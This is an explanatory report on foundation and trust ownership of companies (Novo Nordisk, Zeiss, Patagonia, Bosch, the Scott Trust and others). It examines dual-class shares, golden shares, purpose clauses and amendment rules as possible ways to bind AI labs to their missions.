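# Industrial foundations and steward-ownership trusts as models for holding AI labs

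## What a foundation-owned company is

An industrial foundation, which lawyers also call an "enterprise foundation", is a foundation without owners or members that controls one or more business companies. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the German optics company Carl Zeiss and the Swiss watchmaker Rolex each have one as their controlling owner. In Britain and the United States a trust often plays this role, as at the chocolate maker Hershey and the clothing company Patagonia. In all these cases a founder or a later owner permanently gave control to a body that nobody can buy and that must use its control for a stated purpose.

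AI labs have drawn new interest to the arrangement. A lab's leaders may promise to build the technology safely and for everyone's benefit, raise money and hire people on the strength of that promise, and later change their minds. Ordinary company law does little to stop them if the shareholders agree, and shareholders who stand to profit from the change have good reason to agree. One proposed answer is to give control of the lab to a foundation or trust whose members have nothing to gain by selling it. Whether that would work depends on which powers the foundation or trust actually has and on the people who hold them.

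### Shares, boards, foundations and trusts

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally entitles its holder to part of any profit the company pays out (the dividend) and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders' most important vote is to choose the board of directors, the small group that hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Whoever holds more than half the votes can usually choose the directors and, through them, the managers. In an ordinary company, anyone with enough money can try to buy that majority.

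A foundation is a legal person, like a company, so it can own property and sign contracts, but it has no shareholders. Under Danish law, according to Philea (2021), the association of European philanthropic foundations, a foundation has its own assets, irrevocably separated from the founder; it supports at least one specified purpose; its board governs independently of the founder; and nobody outside it holds property rights in it. The purpose can be almost anything, but the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School notes that it cannot be solely to benefit the founder or close relatives.

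A trust can achieve a similar result. Trustees hold property and must by law use it for someone else's benefit. The beneficiaries are usually named people or groups, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A perpetual purpose trust instead serves a stated purpose and has no end date. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has allowed these trusts to have non-charitable purposes since 2008, according to Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026).

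A public benefit corporation, by contrast, keeps its shareholders and may pay them as much of its profit as it likes. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter obliges directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's founding document. This duty is weak, since directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders, not the public the company is meant to benefit, can sue to enforce the duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The form therefore lets directors pursue a mission but does little to hold them to it if they and the large shareholders lose interest, a gap that advocates of foundation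 control want to fill.

### From the founder's charter to the managers

Hempel, a Danish paint maker, is a simple example. Its founder wrote a charter, the document that fixes a foundation's purposes and organisation, and gave the foundation his shares. The foundation's board votes those shares and so elects the company's board, which hires the managers who run the business. The company pays dividends to the foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) quote the charter's purpose clause as a typical one in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, a study of 110 Danish companies. Under the clause, the foundation's first task is to secure the continuation and development of the Hempel companies "on a sound business and economic basis". To the extent that it has done that, it is to spend profits on cultural, social, scientific and other charitable causes, chiefly maritime ones.

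Here, "the foundation" means the controlling body, the foundation or trust that holds the decisive voting or appointment rights over a company. Its board members are called guardians. The founder picks the first guardians, who then generally pick their own successors, so the board is self-appointing. Guardians receive a fixed fee and no shares or options in the company. Only the charter and, in serious cases, the state have authority over them.

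### Where the form is common

Foundation ownership is rare worldwide. *Foundation Ownership Around the World*, a book chapter with preliminary estimates, puts foundation-owned companies at 0.6% of listed companies and 1.1% of stock market value, with Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as the exceptions. It is most common in Denmark, where the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the first industrial foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation, in 1876. Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations* now counts nearly 1,000 foundation-controlled companies among the country's 300,000 active businesses. Though few, they are so large that in 2018 Hansmann and Thomsen put their share of the Danish stock market's value at 70%. Foundation-owned companies also exist in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Norway, France and Britain, and charitable trusts control the Tata group in India.

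The United States had many industrial foundations until 1969, when Congress passed a tax law that prevents most private foundations from holding more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. Because of that law, the American cases look improvised, using trusts and unusual kinds of charity where a Danish founder would set up a foundation.

The literature often cites the same few companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the maker of the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, and funds medical research. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all of the Zeiss optics business, and the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation owns all of Rolex. A Dutch foundation owns the Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores. The Milton Hershey School Trust holds most of the votes in Hershey and uses its profits to fund a free school for children in need. The Scott Trust owns the British newspaper *The Guardian*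 and exists to protect its independence. Since 2022, a perpetual purpose trust has held all the votes in Patagonia, while a separate nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, receives the profits and spends them on conservation.

### Why economists expected such companies to do badly

Foundations and charities of this kind are subject to what Hansmann named the non-distribution constraint in 1980. A nonprofit may earn a profit and pay its staff, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Hansmann argued that the rule protects people who cannot judge what they are getting. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad never sees whether the food arrived, and so prefers an organisation whose managers cannot keep unspent money. The rule also gives managers less reason to save money, since they cannot keep the savings.

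Hansmann and Thomsen argue that in an industrial foundation, the founder needs this protection because he wants the company to outlive him and will not be around to check on it. The constraint removes most of the guardians' financial motive to betray him. Customers don't need it to buy beer or hearing aids, but the public is in much the same position as the founder when it deals with an AI lab, because it cannot inspect the lab's safety work and the lab's promises concern events years away.

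The case against foundation ownership comes from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one person (the agent) runs things with another person's money. Its classic statement is Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides decisions into management (proposing and carrying them out) and control (approving them and monitoring the results). Fama and Jensen argued that when managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, an organisation will survive only if other people control those decisions. In a listed company the board does this, and the stock market provides a further check. If directors grow too close to managers to oversee them, a buyer can acquire the shares and replace both. Fama and Jensen called the takeover market an "external court of last resort".

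A nonprofit has no shares, so its managers are safe from takeover and no shareholders can vote out its board. Fama and Jensen thought the nonprofits that survive make up for this missing discipline by having few or no managers on the board and filling it with unpaid members who are substantial donors and want their money well spent.

An industrial foundation lacks even this second safeguard. Its main donor is usually dead, its income comes from dividends rather than new gifts, and its guardians are paid appointees. Danish foundation-owned companies have nevertheless been about as profitable as others, although Hansmann and Thomsen say simple agency theory would lead one to expect them to perform poorly. A takeover bidder would punish managers for spending money on safety just as it would for wasting it, so removing the threat of takeover is part of what a mission-minded founder wants. Such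 a founder should worry instead that nobody can remove guardians who have stopped caring.

### Two models and two kinds of mission drift

Companies controlled by nonprofits can be as different as Rolex and Patagonia. Eldar and Ørberg's main contribution is to classify these companies by why a nonprofit would want to control them.

In the income-generating model, a foundation controls a company so that its profits can fund charitable work. The company behaves much like its competitors. Most endowments hold a spread of shares instead, but a controlling owner can decide when the company pays dividends, and a strong brand or patented medicine keeps earning in a recession, when an ordinary portfolio shrinks. Under this model, the foundation should sell the company if it stops being a dependable source of income. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, did so in 1995, when it sold its last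 shares in the drug company Wellcome to Glaxo.

In the socially oriented model, the nonprofit controls a company so that the company itself pursues a social mission. Greyston Bakery in New York, which is owned by a charitable foundation, hires people without interviews or background checks. Other companies in this group supply public goods that the market underprovides and the law does not require. Eldar and Ørberg mention environmental standards, ethical journalism and the responsible development of AI. A plain charity could in principle pursue such a mission, but heavy commercial activity can endanger its tax exemption, and it cannot sell shares to raise capital, which an AI lab needs in enormous amounts.

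Eldar and Ørberg's table places Novo Nordisk, Zeiss, Rolex, IKEA and Hershey under the income-generating model and lists each company's own social mission as "None". Anthropic is in the socially oriented group, as was OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. Patagonia is a hybrid because its profits pay for conservation and its purpose trust must also keep the clothing business environmentally sound. *The Guardian* is not in the table, but it belongs in the socially oriented group because its trust exists to protect the newspaper's independence.

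This classification is a little too simple, because many founders saw the company as an end in itself rather than as a source of grants or a social project. Hempel's charter puts the company's survival first and charity second, and Eldar and Ørberg themselves note that the charters of the Zeiss and Carlsberg foundations oblige them to run particular businesses.

Mission drift, a gradual departure from the stated purpose without a formal change to it, takes a different form in each model. In the income-generating model, money may never reach the charitable cause because the guardians keep it or let the company reinvest everything. Eldar and Ørberg call this nonprofit mission drift. It used to be widespread. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations distributed nothing in 1982. Regulators can police it fairly easily because they can count what a foundation pays out,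 and both Denmark and the United States now require distributions.

The danger in the socially oriented model is for-profit mission drift, in which the company pursues profit and neglects its mission. A fair-trade importer, for example, may quietly switch to farmers who were already doing well. Progress on the mission is often hard to measure. An outside body can certify that a bank lends to poor households, but Eldar and Ørberg doubt that anyone can do the same for the responsible use of AI. They rely instead on disclosure and government monitoring, which they admit are imperfect. They expect the danger to be greatest where the company depends on outside investors for capital. In the income-generating model, by contrast, outside investors and the foundation both want money, even if they disagree about when to take it out.

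A company can also move from one model to the other. Eldar and Ørberg interpret OpenAI's restructuring as a shift toward income generation, in which the nonprofit focuses more on spending profits on causes such as disease research. Such a shift may make a lab's charity much richer but give it less control over what the company builds.

Hwang and Lund (2025) do not accept this division. They put foundation-owned companies and pure nonprofit businesses in a single class because a self-perpetuating nonprofit board controls the business in both. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), attributes the success of such firms to purpose itself. Eldar and Ørberg reply in *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025) that such accounts often oversimplify, since a foundation may own a brewery merely because breweries produce steady cash. Hwang and Lund may still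 be right about motivation. Hansmann and Thomsen cite an experiment in which people shirked less when their employer gave its income to charity, and that effect could reach a brewery's staff too. But motivated staff do not ensure that a board can hold a company to an unprofitable promise, and on that point Eldar and Ørberg have the stronger argument. This weakens the case for applying the model to AI labs, because most of the famous successes come from companies whose owners never asked them to give up profit for a mission.

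### Steward-ownership

Steward-ownership, the broadest of the terms in use, covers any arrangement in which control of a company stays with people committed to its purpose and nobody can sell that control for private gain. Industrial foundations and perpetual purpose trusts are two ways to do this. The term comes from Purpose, a group of organisations that promotes the idea and says it coined the name in 2015. *Steward Ownership* (Cools and Bueken, 2025) credits the group with the two principles that now define the term in the legal literature.

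Purpose calls the first principle self-determination. Control lies with people closely connected to the company and its mission, who pass it on in trust, and nobody can inherit or buy it. The second is purpose-orientation, which means that profits serve the company's purpose. The company may reinvest them, use them to cover the cost of capital or give them to charity, but its owners may not take them for personal benefit. Impact Terms' *Steward Ownership* adds an asset lock, a rule that keeps the proceeds out of private hands if the company is sold.

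These definitions come from an advocate, since Purpose also advises companies on adopting the structure and helps to finance them. Its two principles describe what a well-made arrangement should achieve, and real companies fit them loosely. Novo Nordisk has outside shareholders who collect dividends every year, so it meets the second principle only if one counts those dividends as a cost of capital. Because gifts to charity are an approved use of profit, a company can satisfy both principles while running its business exactly as its competitors do.

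## Separating the votes from the money

A company that raises money by selling shares normally sells votes with them, so an owner who keeps selling ends up in the minority. Founders who want a foundation to keep control while others supply the capital have to separate the two. They can give the foundation's shares extra votes or issue non-voting shares to everyone else. They can also leave both votes and profits to others and give the foundation a veto over a few decisions.

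### Ten votes to one at Novo Nordisk

A company with dual-class shares has two kinds of share, one of which carries more votes for the same amount of capital. At Novo Nordisk, each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one. Novo Holdings, a company wholly owned by the Novo Nordisk Foundation, owns all the A shares, and the foundation's charter bars it from divesting them. Investors trade the B shares in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, and in total it holds 28.1% of the capital and 77.3% of the votes. In late 2025 the foundation used that majority to replace much of Novo Nordisk's board.

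Suppose the A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital, so that the B shares make up 1 − *a*. For every 10*a* votes on the A shares there are 1 − *a* votes on the B shares. The A shares' portion of all the votes is therefore

10*a* / (10*a* + 1 − *a*) = 10*a* / (1 + 9*a*)

Novo Nordisk's A shares have a face value of DKK 107.5 million out of a total of DKK 446.5 million, so *a* is 0.241 and the formula gives 76.0%. Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025) reports the same figure. Novo Holdings' B shares, another 4% of the capital, account for the remaining 1.3 percentage points.

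| A shares as a portion of the capital | Votes they carry |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% |
| 24.1% (Novo Nordisk) | 76.0% |
| 20% | 71.4% |
| 15% | 63.8% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 9.1% (one eleventh) | 50.0% |
| 5% | 34.5% |

The A shares lose their majority when 10*a* equals 1 − *a*, which happens at one eleventh of the capital, or about 9%. In general, shares with *k* votes each keep a majority until they fall to 1/(*k* + 1) of the capital.

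The foundation's majority of the votes is enough to pass most resolutions at Novo Nordisk, which need only a simple majority. But changing the articles of association, the company's rulebook, requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page. With 28% of the capital, the foundation would normally need other shareholders' support to change the articles. The other shareholders also cannot change them without the foundation.

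### What repeated fundraising does to a majority

A foundation might start out owning all of an AI lab, which then raises money in rounds, each time issuing enough new shares to give that round's investors 20% of the enlarged company. A lab worth $100 billion before such a round would raise $25 billion. With ordinary shares, the foundation loses its majority in the fourth round, when its stake falls to 41%. If its shares carry ten votes each and the investors' shares carry one, it still has 55% of the votes after ten rounds and loses its majority in the eleventh, when it holds 8.6% of the capital. Shares that the lab issues to its staff also reduce the foundation's share of the votes.

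The margin has already narrowed at Novonesis, a Danish maker of enzymes and microbes that the Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls. At the end of 2017, when the company was still called Novozymes, the foundation reported holding about 25% of the capital and 71% of the votes. In 2024 Novozymes merged with Chr. Hansen, another Danish company, and issued new B shares to pay for it. The foundation now has 25.5% of the capital but only 63.4% of the votes. Those figures imply that its ten-vote shares fell from roughly 18% of the capital to 11.5%. The foundation also holds B shares, which add to its voting margin. If it bought none of the new shares, Novonesis could issue B shares equal to about 55% of its present capital before the foundation's votes dropped to half. For Novo Nordisk the equivalent figure is about 170%.

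The foundation's charter obliges it to keep control of both companies, so these figures limit how much equity either company can sell. The foundation could raise that limit by buying part of a new share issue, since Novo Holdings also manages an investment portfolio of DKK 238 billion. A foundation whose only asset was its stake in an AI lab would have no funds to buy new shares.

Novo Nordisk has recently moved in the other direction. It earns enough to buy back its own B shares and cancel them, which raises the A shares' portion of the votes. In *Reduction of the share capital* (2024), the company announced that it had cancelled B shares amounting to 1% of its capital. Partly as a result of such cancellations, the foundation's share of the votes has risen from 72.7% at the end of 2012 to 77.3%. Dual-class control therefore grows stronger in a company that produces spare cash, but an AI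 lab building ever larger data centres is likely to consume cash for years, which would weaken that control.

A founder can lower the limit by choosing a higher ratio. At a hundred votes to one, the majority lasts until the foundation's shares fall to about 1% of the capital. Issuing shares without votes removes the limit. At the shipping company A.P. Møller-Mærsk, which a foundation also controls, B shares make up about 38% of the capital and carry no votes, according to a presentation by Pindborg. OpenAI's nonprofit has a 26% stake in the restructured company, as Eldar and Ørberg note, but it chooses the directors through separate Class N shares, so this power does not shrink with its stake.

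Investors dislike such terms. ISS, a firm that advises large shareholders on how to vote, generally recommends voting against directors of major listed companies with unequal voting rights. That advice has little effect where a foundation can elect the directors by itself. Investors have more influence when the company next needs money, because no voting arrangement can make them buy shares. A lab that has to raise another $25 billion next year must listen to potential investors, whether or not they have votes.

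### Patagonia's trust and its charity

Patagonia separated votes from money without bringing in outside investors. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family transferred all their shares to two new bodies. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received 2% of the stock, which carries all the votes. The Holdfast Collective received the other 98%, which carries no votes but is entitled to dividends. Fortune (2022) valued Holdfast's stake at about $3 billion.

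Members of the family and their closest advisers oversee the trust, Fortune reported, and the trust approves appointments to the company's board and changes to its charter. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022) announced that the family would also guide giving by Holdfast, the charity, and keep its seats on the company's board. The announcement contains nothing about who can remove the trust's guardians. A later Fortune newsletter (2022) argued that the Chouinards had given away the profits and kept control, contrary to the popular account that they gave the company away.

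They needed two bodies because of tax law. Holdfast is a 501(c)(4) organisation, according to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*. This is the US tax category for social-welfare groups, which may support political candidates. Because Holdfast is not a private foundation, it is exempt from the 20% limit on business holdings that ended most American industrial foundations. Eldar and Ørberg explain that Holdfast pays no tax on what it receives from Patagonia because it does not manage the company, so the money counts as passive income. That is why a separate body, the trust, runs the company.

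A Fortune headline put Chouinard's tax saving at $700 million. The family cannot spend that saving because it no longer owns the shares. The family's lasting benefit is control of a company that an heir might otherwise have had to sell.

The structure was still in place in November 2025, when Patagonia (2025) released its first full report on its social and environmental record, which the law does not require of a private company. The company had projected that it would pay Holdfast about $100 million a year, depending on the health of the business, but it has paid less. It paid $50 million in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Use Company Profits for Climate Change*, and FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report* put the total by late 2025 at $180 million. The company has also had to cut costs, and in June 2024 it asked dozens of employees to relocate or leave,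 Fortune reported.

None of this has threatened the trust's control, because Holdfast has no votes to use against a board that pays it too little. Commercial investors would be less patient and would want to know before investing how they could get their money back.

### Bosch's division between capital and votes

At the German engineering company Bosch, a charity holds nearly all the capital and a separate trust holds most of the votes. The charity, Robert Bosch Stiftung, transferred its voting rights to the trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand. Bosch describes the trust's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence and especially its financial independence.

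The current split dates from a change the family announced in December 2020. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020), the family moved its 7.4% stake into two nonprofit bodies. The charity ended up with about 94% of the capital, including 2% that it administers for one of those bodies. The other, ERBO II, received 5.4%, and the company itself holds the remaining 0.6%. The family kept 0.001% of the capital but around 7% of the votes, about 7,000 times its share of the capital, which leaves about 93% of the votes for the trust. In its latest corporate profile, Bosch (2026) still reports that the charity holds 94% of the capital and the trust holds a majority of the votes.

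Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains the separation on the grounds that a charitable institution should not engage in corporate activity. It quotes Hans Merkle, who led Bosch's management in 1972, on the advantage of working for the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices". The charity can spend its dividends without being responsible for how the company operates, and managers don't have to adjust the business to suit the charity.

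This makes sense in the income-generating model, but it would suit a mission-driven AI lab poorly. A charity with 94% of the capital and no votes could do nothing if the lab abandoned its safety commitments, and a voting trust with the same task as Bosch's would only have to check that the lab remained solvent and independent. The lab's founders would need to make the public mission part of the voting body's duties.

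AI labs would also need to raise money. At Patagonia and Bosch, a charity owns the non-voting capital, having received existing shares, and the separation determines who benefits from profits the company already makes. A lab could copy the voting arrangement, but it would have to sell the non-voting shares to investors who expect a return.

### Golden shares

A golden share carries little or no claim on profit but lets its holder veto a sale or a change of purpose. Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company with about 4,000 shareholders, has one with a face value of 25 pence, which it calls the Guardians' share. It is held by a small company set up for the purpose, whose three members are a trading arm of the charity Oxfam, the development lender Oikocredit, and a body representing coffee growers' cooperatives.

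On its website, in Cafédirect's *Farmer voice*, the company tells the public that these guardians can "overpower any decision (shareholder or otherwise)" that might derail its good work. The rights listed in Cafédirect's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) are much narrower:

- The guardians appoint one director, on a board that currently has seven.
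- The company needs their consent to change its legal objects or the key principles of its "Gold Standard".
- It must consult them before changing the wording of the full Gold Standard. If they do not all agree, the proposal goes to the shareholders as a special resolution.

The listed rights do not include a veto over a sale, so they would not stop the other shareholders from selling a majority of the company to a single buyer. The guardians' ordinary shares may protect the company better than the golden share does. Together the three members own about 40% of the ordinary shares, which is enough to defeat a special resolution because British company law requires 75% of the votes to pass one.

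The guardians also cannot make the business profitable. Cafédirect's articles reserve a third of its profits for strengthening growers' organisations. After years of losses, the company modified that formula in 2010, and it next met the original commitment in 2025. It paid no dividend for that year, and its directors reported a material uncertainty about whether it could continue trading. Its bank loans are secured on all the group's assets and carry conditions on turnover and profit. A bank can demand changes when a borrower misses such targets, but the guardians have no comparable power over the managers if the company neglects the growers.

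Some golden shares carry broader powers. The US government's share in U.S. Steel, obtained in June 2025 as a condition for approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel, comes with a board seat, vetoes over key decisions and the power to block the relocation of assets, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). The chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely has a more typical version, in which, according to the law firm Bates Wells, a foundation's three "Mission Guardians" can veto changes to the mission clauses in the company's articles.

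American advocates of steward-ownership have combined the veto with non-voting shares. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) examines the charters of the first two US companies to do this, the clothing manufacturer Ziel and the art seller Creative Action Network. Founders, staff and other insiders hold the votes. Outside investors hold shares without ordinary votes, although some exceptional steps, such as a merger, may need their approval. A foundation holds the golden share and can veto a sale or liquidation, a change to the stated public benefit, or a grant of votes to outsiders.

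These companies repay investors by buying back their shares at a fixed multiple of the original price, for example five times, using a set portion of after-tax earnings. Investors cannot count on a takeover or a stock market listing to repay them. Because the buybacks depend on earnings, they are poorly suited to a lab that spends more than it makes. Even Ziel, a small clothing firm, had trouble persuading investors. Its founder, Marleen Vogelaar, recalled that many were reluctant to accept a deal without voting rights and worried about their return.

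Thomas's main objection is that the design may entrench managers, leaving them with control that nobody else can end. The golden shareholder can stop them from selling the company, but it cannot order them to pursue the mission or dismiss them for ignoring it. The investors cannot dismiss them either, because they have no votes.

The online marketplace Etsy, Thomas's example of mission drift, shows how little a veto covers. Etsy began as a site for handmade goods with a strong social mission, and listed its shares in 2015. Two years later, after investors complained about slow sales growth, its board dismissed the chief executive and hired a former eBay executive to replace him. The company disbanded the team that oversaw its social mission, and users complained that the site was full of mass-produced goods. Etsy made these changes without being sold, so a veto over a sale would not have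 prevented them. Keeping votes away from outside investors might have let the chief executive keep his job, but it would equally have protected a chief executive who had lost interest in the mission.

Thomas proposes writing measurable social targets into the charter and giving investors power over the company if it misses them. This would let investors act against managers who neglect the mission, provided that the targets accurately reflect it. A clothing company can count the garments it makes to order, but an AI lab would have to define responsible development precisely enough to determine when power should transfer. Those investors might also prefer faster growth.

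## Purpose clauses and bars on sale

A foundation that holds most of the votes in a company can use them to sell it, break it up or change its business, unless the foundation's own charter forbids this. Founders who wanted to bind later boards have mostly used four provisions:

- An objects clause states what the foundation is for.
- A duty to keep control names a company that the foundation must hold on to, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's charter does.
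- Limits on selling shares state when, if ever, the foundation may part with some of them.
- An amendment rule settles who may change the charter, and on what grounds.

How well the charter binds the guardians depends heavily on its amendment rule. If they can rewrite the charter whenever they like, they can remove any restriction it places on them.

A company with a social mission usually states that mission in its own charter too. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the nonprofit parent is there partly to stop outside investors from altering that text, which it can do if it has enough votes or a veto. The foundation itself has no parent, so only its amendment rule, and any court or regulator that can enforce that rule, can stop its guardians from altering its charter.

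### Precise and broad purposes

The current statute of the Carl Zeiss Foundation (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, 2021) contains one precise purpose and one broad one. The first is to uphold the precision engineering industry by continuing to run two named companies, the optics maker Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. Guardians who closed the optics business and bought hotels would clearly breach it. The second is to promote "general economic, scientific and charitable interests and institutions". Alone, this wording would cover almost any respectable grant, so later clauses narrow it to science, mathematics and good causes near the companies' works.

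A broad purpose lets a board adapt to events its founder could not foresee, but it also lets the board justify opposite decisions on the same grounds. The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a board could cite that mission for releasing a powerful model, withholding it, or restructuring the company to raise more money.

A court can more easily enforce a precise purpose, such as keeping the shares, because it can check whether the foundation still owns them. But the guardians could fulfil a duty to keep control of a named AI lab while the lab dropped every safety commitment it had made. If the founder wrote those commitments into the charter, they would soon go out of date. For example, if a founder had listed in 2020 the tests a model must pass, those tests would probably reveal little about today's models.

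### Ernst Abbe's foundation

Ernst Abbe, a physicist and Carl Zeiss's business partner in Jena, set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889, the year after Zeiss died. The foundation became the sole owner of the Zeiss company in 1891 and of Schott in 1919. When Abbe issued its first statute in 1896, he told the workforce that he hoped both businesses would thrive "to the advantage of all who enter their portals".

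He meant this literally, and nine of the current statute's 33 sections still deal with employees. They set a normal working day of eight hours, forbid compulsory overtime, and entitle staff to a pension they can claim in court and to payment for inventions the company uses. Collective agreements can override some of these rules. Staff who joined before the age of 40 and are dismissed through no fault of their own after at least five years receive compensation for any future pension rights they lose. The formula multiplies the monthly pension earned so far by a quarter of the months worked, so someone with ten years' service and €200 a month of accrued pension would get 200 × 120/4, or €6,000. Other terms are outdated, such as the guarantee of 15 working days' paid leave, which is now below the German legal minimum of 20 days for a five-day week.

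Abbe also wanted the businesses to support research. His statute gave the University of Jena whatever income remained after investment and reserves. The present version lets the foundation fund universities and research institutes more widely, but limits how much it can take out of the companies. It cannot take anything from a company whose equity ratio, the share of its assets financed by its owner's money, is 20% or less. Even when the ratio is above 40%, the foundation can take no more than 14% of the year's profit, though it must then take at least 5%.

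Abbe's statute declared in three places that the foundation and its original works would remain in Jena for ever, but the division of Germany ended that arrangement. On 1 June 1948 the Soviet occupiers expropriated the Jena works without compensation. David's *Die CARL-ZEISS-STIFTUNG steht*, a brochure from the western side, put the loss at more than half a billion marks and called it a grave threat to the foundation's existence.

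Zeiss and Schott continued in West Germany, at Oberkochen and Mainz, and in 1949 the authorities in Stuttgart added Heidenheim, near Oberkochen, as a second seat of the foundation. Until 1959 the managing boards of the two companies also exercised the foundation's powers, so the managers supervised themselves. The boards then handed those powers to the education ministry of the state of Baden-Württemberg. East Germany ran the Jena works as a state enterprise, and the two sides fought over the Zeiss name in foreign courts. After reunification in 1990, the western companies took back large parts of the Jena works.

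No founder's text could have stopped the Soviet army. In the West, the foundation survived because officials set aside a clause that Abbe had meant to be permanent. A founder who makes a clause unalterable takes the risk that a similar emergency will require changing it.

### From operator to shareholder

Until 2004 the foundation itself ran Zeiss and Schott and owed their debts, because neither was a separate legal entity. The rules it adopted in the reform suggest two problems with this arrangement.

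One problem was shared risk. If Schott had failed, its creditors could have pursued the foundation and, through it, the assets of Zeiss. The new statute requires the two businesses to be legally independent companies, forbids the foundation to take on liabilities for either, and requires each business to avoid endangering the other. The second problem was capital. Neither business had shares it could sell to raise money, even to save itself. On 1 July 2004 both became stock companies with the foundation as their only shareholder, which made it possible for an outsider to invest in one of them.

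SCHOTT's web page *Carl Zeiss Foundation* states that the foundation may not sell its shares in its two companies. The statute makes an exception if a company's continued existence is under threat. The foundation may then sell shares in that company or let it issue new ones to outsiders, but only if five people all agree: the science ministers of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia, who administer the foundation, and the three members of its Shareholder Council, who vote its shares. The proceeds of a partial sale go first to the company in trouble, and those of a complete sale go to the other company, so the foundation cannot use such a sale to raise money for grants.

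The companies themselves have much more freedom. They may sell businesses or move them into subsidiaries, as long as they do not become mere financial holding companies. In 2023, Schott listed its drug-packaging subsidiary on the stock exchange and kept a majority stake. Zeiss's medical technology subsidiary also has outside shareholders.

A ban that covers only the sale of an AI lab's own shares would leave a serious gap in its charter. Without breaking the ban, the lab could move its best models and the staff who built them into a subsidiary, then sell most of the subsidiary. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover the models and the computing contracts as well as the shares.

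### Who can amend the Zeiss statute

Only the two ministers can amend the statute, with the consent of the state's foundation regulator. They must show that changed legal, technical or economic conditions have made a provision unworkable, or soon will, or that keeping it would obviously conflict with the founder's intentions. They may change only as much as the problem requires and must give written reasons.

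They must also notify the workforce. Any employee, any member of either company's executive board, and any of Abbe's descendants living in Germany, to the third generation, can then challenge the amendment in court within twelve months. Few charters give so many people the right to sue. The court can cancel the amendment but cannot award damages. The workforce can therefore defend the foundation's purpose even if the ministers, the managers and the regulator all agree to change it.

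The statute lists provisions that nobody may alter, including the purposes and the amendment rule, but the ban on selling shares is not among them. The ministers could therefore try to relax the ban, for example to admit a minority investor when neither company was in danger. Selling both companies outright would be much harder to justify, because the unalterable clauses oblige the foundation to keep running them and state that its assets consist of their shares.

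Even this protection has limits. Once the period for legal challenges has passed, the statute treats an amendment as the founder's own intention. The next amendment must then be compatible with the altered text, so a series of small changes could move the foundation far from what Abbe wanted without any one of them looking like a breach. German law also allows foundations, in principle, to change supposedly unalterable clauses when circumstances have changed, as the German bar association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) points out in its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026).

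### The Scott Trust and the Observer

In 1936 John Scott, the owner of the *Manchester Guardian*, gave his shares to a trust, because death duties might otherwise have forced his heirs to sell the paper. His father, C. P. Scott, had edited it for 57 years. He considered a newspaper much more than a business, but he also thought that it "has to pay in the material sense in order to live", according to an exhibit from the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, available on Discover Leveson.

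In 2008 a limited company, The Scott Trust Limited, replaced the Scott Trust. This removed the time limit that English law places on private trusts, because a company can last indefinitely. But under British company law, a company's members can change even a specially protected provision in its articles if they all agree, so the purpose can still be altered.

The Scott Trust is a company that owns Guardian Media Group, which publishes the Guardian, and a separate endowment fund, according to its annual report (2025). Under the objects clause in its *Governance Framework* (2025), the company's main object is to secure "the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". Its subsidiary object is to promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, as far as this is consistent with the main one.

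The clause does not mention the *Observer*, the world's oldest Sunday newspaper, which the group had owned since 1993. In late 2024 the group agreed to sell it to Tortoise Media, a much younger company specialising in slow, in-depth news. Tortoise paid what the *Financial Times* called a "small sum" and promised to invest $32 million in the paper over five years, according to Semafor's *Sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media approved by board* (2024). The Scott Trust took a minority stake in Tortoise.

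In November the journalists' union branch passed a motion calling the sale a "betrayal" of the trust's commitment to the *Observer*, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted by Nieman Lab (2024). In December the journalists held a 48-hour strike, the first by the papers' staff in decades. The branch reported that 93% of members had backed the action. When the trust then approved the deal in principle, the branch accused it of undermining its own values and causing "a crisis in governance" (London Freelance, *Guardian and Observer NUJ branch statement*). The journalists had planned two more days of strikes for the following week, and the group confirmed the sale on 18 December.

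The trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, had told staff that the trust had set criteria for the sale and that the deal now met them (Phillips, 2024, *Staff react with fury to the Observer sale*). In public, he argued that the deal would bring the *Observer* new investment and readers and "enhance the role liberal journalism plays in our society" (ABC News, *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*).

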